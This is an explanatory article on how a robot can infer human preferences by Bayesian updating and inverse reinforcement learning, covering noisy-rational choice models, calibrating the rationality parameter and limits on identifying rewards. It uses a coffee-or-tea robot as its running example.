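# How a robot should update its beliefs about human preferences through interaction

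## What does it mean for a robot to learn a person's preferences rationally?

Preference learning is the study of how a machine can work out what a person wants from what that person says and does. It matters because designers can rarely write down all of a person's wishes beforehand. People differ, find it hard to quantify how much one thing matters relative to another, and leave out whatever they take for granted. An assistant therefore often has to start work before it knows what would count as good work, and learn as it goes. Researchers tend to call the assistant a "robot" whether or not it has a body, and the same theory covers a kitchen machine, a medical advice program and a chatbot.

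### The parts of the problem

A household robot in a new home can make coffee or tea, but it does not know which the person wants. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it. In this example, one possible reward function gives coffee a score of 1 and tea a score of 0, and the other gives coffee 0 and tea 1. The *preference parameter*, written θ (theta), is the unknown quantity that determines which reward function is this person's. Here θ has only two possible values, coffee and tea. For a robot with more to do, it might be a long list of weights for quiet, speed, cleanliness and cost.

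The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over θ. This belief is called the *prior* before the person has spoken and the *posterior* after an observation. To update the prior, the robot needs an *observation model*, which is an assumption about how likely the person is to say or do each possible thing under each value of θ. For behaviour richer than a one-word answer, the usual assumption is that people sometimes pick worse options but pick better ones more often. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what it has seen so far.

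θ describes the person, and the robot's job is to serve the reward function that θ fixes, which is different from adopting it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the point with the same drink. What people do in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, and a robot can learn this by watching. If it then took the learned reward function for its own, it would want coffee, which helps nobody. Their remedy is to give the robot one fixed objective, the person's reward, and to let only its knowledge of that reward change.

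If the person says "tea", the word is an obstacle for a robot with the built-in goal of making coffee, but a robot whose goal is the person's reward gains useful information about that goal, which has not changed. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, compares this with employment, where an employer has to find incentives that align an employee's interests with the firm's, whereas the robot has no interests of its own to align. The robot differs from the person only in not knowing θ.

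### Updating on an answer

Suppose the robot's prior probability that a person prefers coffee is 0.7, perhaps because seven in ten households in its records do. It asks the person, who answers over the noise of a running tap. Under the robot's observation model, the answer it hears matches the person's preference 80% of the time, whichever drink the person wants.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior. For an observation o,

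P(θ | o) = P(o | θ) × P(θ) / P(o).

The robot hears "coffee" if the person wants coffee and the answer is right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or if the person wants tea and the answer is wrong, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total probability of hearing "coffee" is 0.62, so the posterior probability that the person wants coffee is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.903. The probability of hearing "tea" is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38, and the posterior for coffee is then 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.368.

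The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds for coffee are 7 to 3. An answer is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so "coffee" multiplies the odds by four and "tea" divides them by four. Two answers of "coffee" would give odds of 112 to 3, a belief of 0.974, and one answer of each kind would return the belief to 0.7. This holds only if errors in the two answers are independent. If the tap is still running and makes the robot mishear the word the same way twice, the second answer adds much less evidence than the first, and a robot that multiplies by four again will be too confident.

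### Conservation of expected evidence

Before it asks, the robot can already work out both posteriors and how likely it is to end up with each. Weighted by their probabilities they average

0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70,

which is the prior again. The numbers are nothing special. Multiplying each possible posterior by the chance of the observation that leads to it gives the joint probability of that observation and θ, and adding those up over all observations gives back P(θ). Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the result the name that stuck in writing about AI. Statisticians and philosophers had it earlier. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, trace it through work by Goldstein, van Fraassen and Skyrms in the 1980s and 1990s, and explain it this way: someone who has stated their hypotheses and priors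 has thereby already stated what data they expect, so merely thinking about those data cannot teach them anything. If the robot expected to be at 0.8 after the answer, on average, it would already have grounds to be at 0.8 now.

The robot can predict that its belief will probably rise, since it has a 62% chance of hearing "coffee", but it cannot expect a rise on average. The likely move is up by 0.203 and the less likely one is down by 0.332, and the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) uses the extreme case of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Nearly every observation will raise the belief a little, but a single counterexample would destroy it.

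Metodiev and colleagues work through a milder case. An analyst compares two hypotheses about a process that yields successes and failures. The first is that the chance of success is exactly one half, and the second is that it could be anything between zero and one. The analyst starts out considering them equally likely. After five successes in a row, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a failure, which has a probability of about 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is still 0.84, and it would be the same if the analyst looked a hundred observations ahead.

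The robot can still learn, because the average is taken over its own uncertainty. A housemate who knows that the person wants tea can predict that the robot has an 80% chance of hearing "tea" and that its belief in coffee will fall from 0.7 to about 0.475 on average. If the person wanted coffee, the housemate would expect that belief to rise to about 0.796. The belief moves towards the truth on average in both cases, but the robot can't tell beforehand which direction that is.

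The rule forbids treating every possible answer as support for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example is the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which the priest Friedrich Spee described how witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, since witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. A robot would make the same mistake if it took "coffee" as a request for coffee and "tea" as politeness from someone who would really like coffee. Suppose this robot starts with a 0.70 probability that the person wants coffee, and sells a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if they do. Whatever the person then says, the robot's probability rises, so it will buy the ticket back for more than 0.70 and lose money.

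Arguments of this kind, which philosophers call Dutch books, are one of several ways to justify Bayes' rule. Metodiev and colleagues also list Cox's derivation from axioms about reasonable expectation and Joyce's argument that beliefs which obey the laws of probability lie closer to the truth. They also prove that once someone has settled how to respond to broad events, such as "the first five trials were all successes", only one way of responding to each detailed outcome keeps expected belief equal to present belief, apart from cases of probability zero. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes Bayes' rule for the broad events, so it shows that the rule is internally consistent but will do less to persuade someone who rejects it from the start.

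The philosopher Kevin Dorst holds that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their beliefs will move, and he applies this to political polarisation. The critical post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* (2023) defends the orthodox view that they cannot. Whoever is right about people, the dispute has little bearing on the kitchen robot. It has a fixed list of hypotheses, a stated observation model and a rule for combining them, so the probability-weighted average of its possible future beliefs must equal its current belief. If its belief drifts in a direction it could have foreseen, the robot has an error somewhere.

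### Three demands on a rational learner

Coherent updating, the subject so far, is only one of the things people mean when they call a learner rational. It constrains the robot's beliefs but not its actions, so a robot could compute its posteriors perfectly and still pour tea every time, whatever it learned about the person's preferences.

A rational robot must also choose by expected reward. It scores each action under every value of θ, weights the scores by its belief, and takes the action with the highest total. With the simple scores above, it makes whichever drink the person more probably wants. But suppose it is evening, and someone who wants tea and gets coffee will lie awake half the night, an outcome worth −2. At a belief of 0.7, coffee has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and tea has 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The robot should make tea, even though it thinks the person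 probably wants coffee. If it first hears "coffee" and its belief rises to 0.903, the totals become about 0.71 for coffee and 0.10 for tea, so it should make coffee. A robot that considered only the most probable θ would make coffee in both cases.

The third demand is to plan knowing that more evidence is coming. Russell shows that this is a separate demand, because if the robot could never learn more about θ, its uncertainty would make no practical difference. It could average the two reward functions into one, with coffee worth 0.7 and tea 0.3 on the first morning's scores, and act as though the average were true. This fails once the person can answer questions, because no answer changes the averaged scores. A robot that uses them has no reason to ask, and its expected reward is 0.70. A robot that keeps the two reward functions separate can ask, make the drink it hears, and be right 80%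 of the time. The difference of 0.10 is the value of information in this example, and the robot should ask as long as the question inconveniences the person by less than that.

A robot can plan to learn without asking questions. Both drinks need hot water, so a sensible robot puts the kettle on and leaves the choice until the person has come downstairs and given some sign of which one they want. To do this, the robot has to take into account that it will know more in five minutes. A correct posterior and the habit of picking the best drink at each moment are not enough.

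### Where the ideas come from

Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by assigning probabilities and values to the outcomes, faced this problem long before roboticists did. They call reward "utility", and their classic way to measure it is the standard gamble, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. The analyst offers a person a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of the certain outcome is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the two.

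The method is exact in theory but exhausting to use in a clinic. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies prenatal testing, where the available tests raise the risk of miscarriage and a realistic model has more than seventy outcomes to value. Clinicians had often used one set of utilities for everybody instead, which led them, for example, to recommend testing for all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how each patient felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The paper therefore treats the patient's utility as a random variable, with a prior that could come from a database of earlier patients. Its program finds the best strategy under its current belief and stops if the expected loss from following that strategy is small enough. Otherwise it selects the most valuable question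 for the patient, updates on the reply and repeats the process.

Their program treated every reply as correct. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allowed replies to be wrong with known probabilities, as the kitchen robot does, and assigned each question a penalty. He also objected to choosing questions one at a time. Sometimes a series of replies could change the decision even though no single reply could, and a program that looks only one question ahead will then never ask. His alternative, which addresses all three demands, was to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden from the chooser. The hidden part is the person's utility function. The program can ask a question, which provides information about that function without changing it,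 or make its decision, which ends the interview.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) developed separately, beginning with a 1998 paper by Russell and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Ng and Russell (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function, whereas IRL looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, which Ng and Russell assumed to be optimal. They thought it could be used to teach machines a skill by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. IRL has a great advantage over the standard gamble because nobody has to answer questions, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell chose among them with a rule of thumb. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Ramachandran and Amir put an explicit prior over rewards in 2007, which gave IRL the kind of belief that elicitation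 researchers already used.

Russell later proposed that AI in general should be built to be uncertain about its objective. His slides for a talk (Russell, 2017) listed three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* refers to "preferences" instead of "values" and calls behaviour the "ultimate" source instead of the "best" one. Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine may be unsure of the state of the world and the effects of its actions, yet mostly kept giving it an objective as if that were certain. The work on elicitation was an exception. Russell's proposal was new in its scope, because it turned a technique for advising patients and shoppers into a condition on how to build any capable machine.

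Without such a condition, a system can do well on the goal its designers wrote down and have no way to detect that it differs from the one they intended. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives the example of recommendation systems that maximise engagement and end up promoting polarising or addictive material. A system that treats the written goal as evidence about the intended one at least has a reason to check whether the two differ. Hadfield-Menell and Russell both develop this idea through assistance games, in which the person and the robot share the person's reward but only the person knows θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

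## How does a person's behaviour become evidence about their preferences?

The person's reply to the kitchen robot's question was easy to interpret, because the robot only had to allow for answers being wrong 20% of the time. Usually the robot has to learn from actions that aren't answers to a question. If the person comes downstairs, takes a jar from the cupboard and fills the kettle, the robot has to judge how likely each of those actions would be if they wanted coffee and if they wanted tea. To do this, it needs an observation model that covers actions in general.

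### Noisily rational choice

Researchers call someone who usually, but not always, picks the better option noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after a formula of the same shape in physics. If a person in situation s can take several actions, the probability that they take action a is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ)).

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with preference parameter θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The formula uses Q instead of the immediate reward because many actions have no value in themselves. For example, few people enjoy folding a paper filter, but it has a high Q for someone who wants coffee because it helps them make it. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the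 probability of taking the best action approaches 1. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b that the person could have taken.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this model into a method for learning rewards. They made two assumptions about the person, whom they call the expert. The expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible and is not experimenting, and the expert's policy does not change with time or with what happened earlier. The second assumption makes the observed actions independent of one another once θ is fixed, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. After it has seen actions a_1 to a_k in situations s_1 to s_k, its posterior is

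P(θ | observations) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i [ exp(β Q(s_i, a_i; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s_i, b; θ)) ].

Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator as a constant. But it varies with θ, because the values of the alternatives also depend on the person's preferences, and recent papers write out the sum. The framework also works with other models of the person. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each model gives a different likelihood.

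The prior can encode a good deal of knowledge about the person's preferences. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the robot knows nothing, priors peaked at zero when most situations probably don't matter to the person, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range when a few goals matter a lot and little else does. They also prove that Ng and Russell's IRL algorithm is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under one of the priors peaked at zero, if the expert is perfect and the robot knows the expert's whole policy.

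The obstacle in practice is computation, because scoring a single candidate θ requires working out the best behaviour under it. Ramachandran and Amir moved between candidates in small steps, so the best behaviour usually changed little from one to the next. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that instead learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it in one step. The largest tasks it handles are two Atari games, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels.

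### How much one choice is worth

Suppose the drink the person wants is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that they want coffee. A person who wants coffee takes it with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a person who wants tea takes coffee with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). The first probability is e^β times the second, so seeing the person take coffee multiplies the odds that they want coffee by e^β. At β = 1, this factor is 2.72 and the robot's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.73. At β = 5, the factor is 148 and the belief rises to 0.993. The spoken answer that was right 80% of the time multiplied the odds by four, the same effect as one choice at a β of about 1.39.

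Five choices of coffee at β = 1 multiply the odds by 2.72 five times, which again comes to 148 and gives a belief of 0.993. Under the model, five mornings of coffee from a rather careless person therefore give the robot as much evidence as one morning from a very careful one. This holds only if the person made a new decision each morning. If they chose coffee once and have reached for the same jar out of habit ever since, the five mornings count as one choice, and the robot's belief should be 0.73. If the robot still multiplies the odds five times, it will put its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 150, when it should be more than 1 in 4. A habit violates Ramachandran and Amir's second assumption, because what the person does today depends on what they did yesterday.

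The size of the value gap matters as much as β. If the right drink were worth only 0.1 more than the wrong one, a single choice at β = 1 would move the belief from 0.5 to 0.525. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only their product from choices. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to a fixed reward scale. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates from behavioural studies of roughly 4 to 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. At β = 4 on that scale, a person choosing between the best and the worst option would pick the worst a little under 2% of the time. In the paper's own setting, where people's values are around half a US cent, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200.

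### Where the exponential comes from

One source is the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It holds that the ratio between a person's chances of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. If someone is twice as likely to choose coffee as tea, also offering juice should not change that ratio. It follows that each option has a positive desirability score, and that a person's chance of choosing an option is proportional to its score.

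Pitis argues that the score must be an exponential of value if the ratio between the chances of two options depends only on the difference d between their values, through some function ψ(d). With three options, the ratio of the first to the second, times the ratio of the second to the third, must equal the ratio of the first to the third. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between the first and second options and d₂ is the difference between the second and third. The only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials exp(βd). The argument doesn't work with only two options, such as coffee and tea or two chatbot answers, because there is no chain of ratios to multiply. In those cases the exponential is a convenient assumption that Luce's axiom does not require.

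The other source is the principle of maximum entropy, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied to learning from demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses it to describe someone who settles for good enough, getting an average reward that falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. The Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to one β. In the drinks example, an average loss of 0.27 gives β = 1, a loss of 0.007 gives β = 5, and a loss of 0.5, the average loss from picking at random, gives β = 0.

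This makes the model a sensible default for a robot that knows roughly how large a person's errors are but nothing about their pattern. If the errors do follow a pattern, the robot's observation model is wrong, and adjusting β can only partly correct for that.

### Every signal is a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues noticed that a robot can use the same formula to interpret many kinds of behaviour besides demonstrations, an idea they call *reward-rational choice*. The robot needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a *grounding*, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the reward of the behaviour it stands for).

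| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two courses of action on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every course of action the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | The robot's behaviour in the test environments when it optimises that function |
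| Off button | Pressing it, or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |

The available options can matter as much as the one the person chooses. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If the robot shows the person two paths that both reach the goal, and the person prefers the one that goes around the rug, the robot learns about the person's preference regarding rugs but not about the goal. If the person demonstrates that same path instead, the alternatives include paths that don't reach the goal, so the robot also learns that the person wants it to get there.

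A single demonstration therefore rules out more reward functions than a single comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that with unlimited feedback, however, comparisons can leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. This is because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, while demonstrations and corrections only rank those that begin in the same state.

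It is easy to get the person's options wrong when they use the off button. Suppose the kitchen robot has started to make coffee, thinks the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and uses β = 1. The person then turns it off, which leaves them with no drink, an outcome worth 0. Coffee is also worth 0 to someone who wants tea, so they would press the button half the time. Coffee is worth 1 to someone who wants it, so they would press the button only 27% of the time. The robot's probability that the person wants tea therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

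Now suppose that the person could also have said "tea, please", and the robot would have switched. A tea drinker then has a better option than the button and presses the button only 21% of the time. A coffee drinker also presses it 21% of the time, since neither stopping nor switching is worth anything to them, so a press leaves the robot's belief at 0.5. Pressing the button is now better evidence that the person does not want a drink at all, a possibility the robot had left out. Somebody who turns a robot off has also decided not to correct it or talk to it, and Jeon and colleagues use the term "meta-choice" for this extra information.

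*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, introduced the idea of treating a written reward function as a choice by the designer rather than a direct statement of what they want. The designer writes a function, watches what the robot does in a few test environments, and keeps the function if the behaviour looks right. The function is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, but poor evidence about anything that never came up there.

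If the test kitchen had no rug, a designer who cares about rugs and one who doesn't would be equally likely to write a reward function that omits rugs. A robot that takes the function literally gives rugs a weight of zero and drives a dripping mop across one. If it instead treats the function as a choice the designer made for the test kitchen, it keeps its prior belief about rugs and can go round the rug or ask.

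Jeon and colleagues tested this in a case study of a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate weightings. A written reward function that worked in two training environments eliminated many of them, but some of the remaining candidates produced bad motions in two new environments. After the designer improved one of the robot's motions and answered one comparison, every candidate still left led to the right behaviour in all four environments.

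The same method applies to evidence that nobody meant to give. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet, because the room could have been in other states, such as one where the carpet was worn. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) sets out six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings and descriptions. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot usually has to guess what the options were, and that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

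### When options are nearly the same

Even a complete list of options can mislead the robot if it counts near-identical items separately. Suppose the cupboard holds one box of tea and three almost identical jars of coffee, and the robot treats them as four options. Everything else is as before, with β = 1, a value gap of 1 and even odds. If the person takes a jar of coffee, the robot's belief that they prefer coffee rises to only 0.63, because the other two jars would have served just as well and so the robot treats the choice as weaker evidence. If the person takes the tea, the robot's belief that they prefer tea rises to 0.81. With one box of tea and one jar of coffee, the robot's belief that the person prefers the drink they chose would rise to 0.73 in either case.

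The problem is an old one in economics, and it is worse for robots because their options are often continuous. A robot arm can pass to the right of an obstacle along countless paths that differ by a millimetre. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment to see how people choose in such cases. They asked 80 people to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group could choose a good path on the left, a good path on the right or a bad path through the obstacle, and chose the left path 47.5% of the time.

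The second group, of 37 people, saw the same paths plus two more on the right, which were as good as the original one there and very similar to it. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides the exponential for each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are, so the three paths on the right count roughly as one. It predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the observed share. Because the group was so small, this result is stronger evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS. Neither model accounted for a mild preference for one of the three paths on the right.

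The choice of model also changes what a robot learns. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that inference was more accurate when the robot assumed the model that had generated them. They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody could list all the possible paths, so the robot used random samples of them. When it learned the laptop task from one demonstration with samples of up to 100 paths, its conclusions were more consistent from sample to sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. This advantage disappeared with samples of 300 or more, and when the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers had no independent record of what the participants wanted, so this test measured only consistency.

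LESS also requires someone to decide which features make two paths similar. The same question comes up with language models. Pitis imagines a model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. A remedy from economics is to group similar options, then choose a group, then choose an option within it.

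### Setting β

Many researchers have set β to 1, or to some other fixed value, for every kind of feedback. But people are more reliable at giving some kinds of feedback than others. Steering a robot arm through a task, for example, is harder than saying which of two motions looks better. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure β separately for each type. They add a calibration phase in which the person is given a reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. Because the robot also knows this function, it can find the β that best fits the person's mistakes.

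In simulated navigation tasks, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then gave the robot five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the robot with the fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. In the kitchen example, a person whose real β is 1 takes the wrong drink 27% of the time. If the robot assumes β = 5 and its first observation is one of these mistakes, it will be 99.3% sure of the wrong preference. If the robot instead assumes β = 1 and the person's real β is 5, it will nearly always lean the right way but need more evidence to be sure. Ghosal and colleagues proved more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their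 true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

In simulations of people with systematic biases, fitting β helped with those who were short-sighted and those who attended only to the most intense moments, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Seven real users then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, with slippery controls that made the demonstrations hard to give. The fitted β improved learning from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, where users made few mistakes. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request.

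How much a request for feedback is likely to reveal depends on β, which measures how reliably a person acts on their preferences. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later, but their experiment assumed that people make no errors. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal more when β is high and comparisons reveal more when it is low. An unreliable person who is free to choose any action will often choose an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can leave the uninformative options out. A weakness of Ghosal and colleagues' method is that it calibrates β using feedback on a goal the person has been given, and people may not give feedback on such a goal in the way they do on their own.

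*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each comparison in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy, explains the person's choice. The higher the estimate, the closer β is to zero and the less the comparison counts.

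Horter and colleagues simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On a test set of 2,900 questions, a model trained on these preferences with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. A model trained with β set for each comparison gave it 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but there was almost no gain for the four where its accuracy was below 55%. The method therefore depends heavily on the judge's existing ability to recognise biased answers, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on the mistakes of real people.

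Once each kind of signal has its own likelihood, the robot can combine the signals by multiplying their likelihoods, so nobody has to decide by hand how much weight a rating should get relative to a demonstration. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. In its model, a stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes add up, with a separate setting for how forgiving the person is, so the timing of a stop is informative too. On a range of simulated tasks, learning from all four signals worked better than learning from any one alone. But when a person stops the robot and then gives the same run a low rating, both signals may be reactions to one mistake, which the robot will count twice.

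## What can behaviour alone not reveal?

Even with a correct observation model and unlimited time to watch, a robot may never find out what a person wants. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, every observation is equally likely under both, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. A robot that starts at 3 to 1 in favour of one of them will still be at 3 to 1 after a million observations. A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data would single it out, and *partially identifiable* if the data can only narrow it down to a set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what that set contains for several common kinds of evidence.

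### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest problem case is a reward function that gives zero to everything. Any behaviour is optimal for someone with no preferences. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of observations can rule out this reward function if the robot assumes only that people act optimally. Observations can rule it out under the noisy-choice model, in which a person with no preferences picks at random. Such a person would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing coffee over tea ten mornings in a row.

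Adding the same constant to every reward usually doesn't change behaviour either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes an exception when the person controls how long the activity lasts. If every minute in the kitchen earned an extra point, someone who could leave at any time would have a reason to stay.

The robot also can't learn the scale of the reward from choices, because they reveal only the product of β and the reward. This is harmless if the robot knows everything else about the reward function. Amin and Singh consider it harmless in general, like the choice between counting in dollars or cents, but a robot that averages over several possible reward functions needs their relative sizes. In the evening example, the robot was 70% sure the person wanted coffee but made tea, because a tea drinker would value tea at 1 and a sleepless night at −2. A tea drinker with half those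 values and twice the β would behave identically, but coffee would then have an expected reward of 0.4 and tea 0.15, so the robot should make coffee.

Less obviously, a reward function can pay people early for progress and take the payment back later. Ng and colleagues introduced this change in 1999 and called it *potential-based shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here action a takes the person from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number and is zero in states where the activity is over. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 when there is hot water and 0 otherwise.

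| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Then make coffee | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Then make tea | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Leave without boiling it | 0 | 0 |

With the second step discounted, boiling the kettle and making coffee is worth 0.9 under both reward functions, while boiling it and making tea is worth 0, as is leaving. Φ subtracts the same amount when the person leaves a state as it added when they reached it, so the value of every action available in state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). This leaves the probabilities from the noisy-choice formula unchanged, so no amount of watching can distinguish a person who wants coffee from one who loves boiling kettles, doesn't care about coffee and hates making tea.

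Skalse and colleagues prove that if the person is noisily rational and the robot knows β, shaping is one of only two ambiguities left, and the other concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. A perfectly rational person's choices leave much more open, because they show which action is best but not by how much. For example, if a noisily rational person with β = 1 picks coffee over tea 73% of the time, the robot can infer that coffee is worth 1 more to them. A perfectly rational person with the same preferences would always pick coffee, so the robot could infer only that coffee is worth more to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning what is good for them. If the robot knows only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can infer their preferred action in each state but, in general,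 nothing more.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity is a property of the model, so a better estimator won't remove it. An extra assumption can remove it, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds on the assumption that the robot knows the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. If the robot knows that walking out of the kitchen is always worth 0, it can reject the shaped reward function above, under which walking out when the kettle has boiled is worth −1.

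### When the ambiguity matters

A robot that makes drinks in the same kitchen can use either reward function in the table, since both lead to the same actions. More generally, Skalse and colleagues consider evidence good enough for a given use if every reward function that fits the evidence gives the same result for that use.

But people often want to use a reward function in new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that used Danish car owners' choices under a very high tax on new cars to predict what would happen under other tax rates. A robot faces the same problem when something in the kitchen changes. If the kettle breaks, a robot that has learned a reward of 0.9 for the act of switching it on will keep doing so, while a robot that has learned the same reward for having hot water will stop.

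When an action's outcome is uncertain, a person's behaviour can reveal at most the action's average value. Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which gives coffee nine times in ten and tea otherwise. An average value of 0.9 per press fits someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, but it also fits someone who values coffee at 0 and tea at 9. If a repair reverses the proportions, a press is worth 0.1 to the first person and 8.1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned value of an action could be any number. Their proof requires rewards to depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

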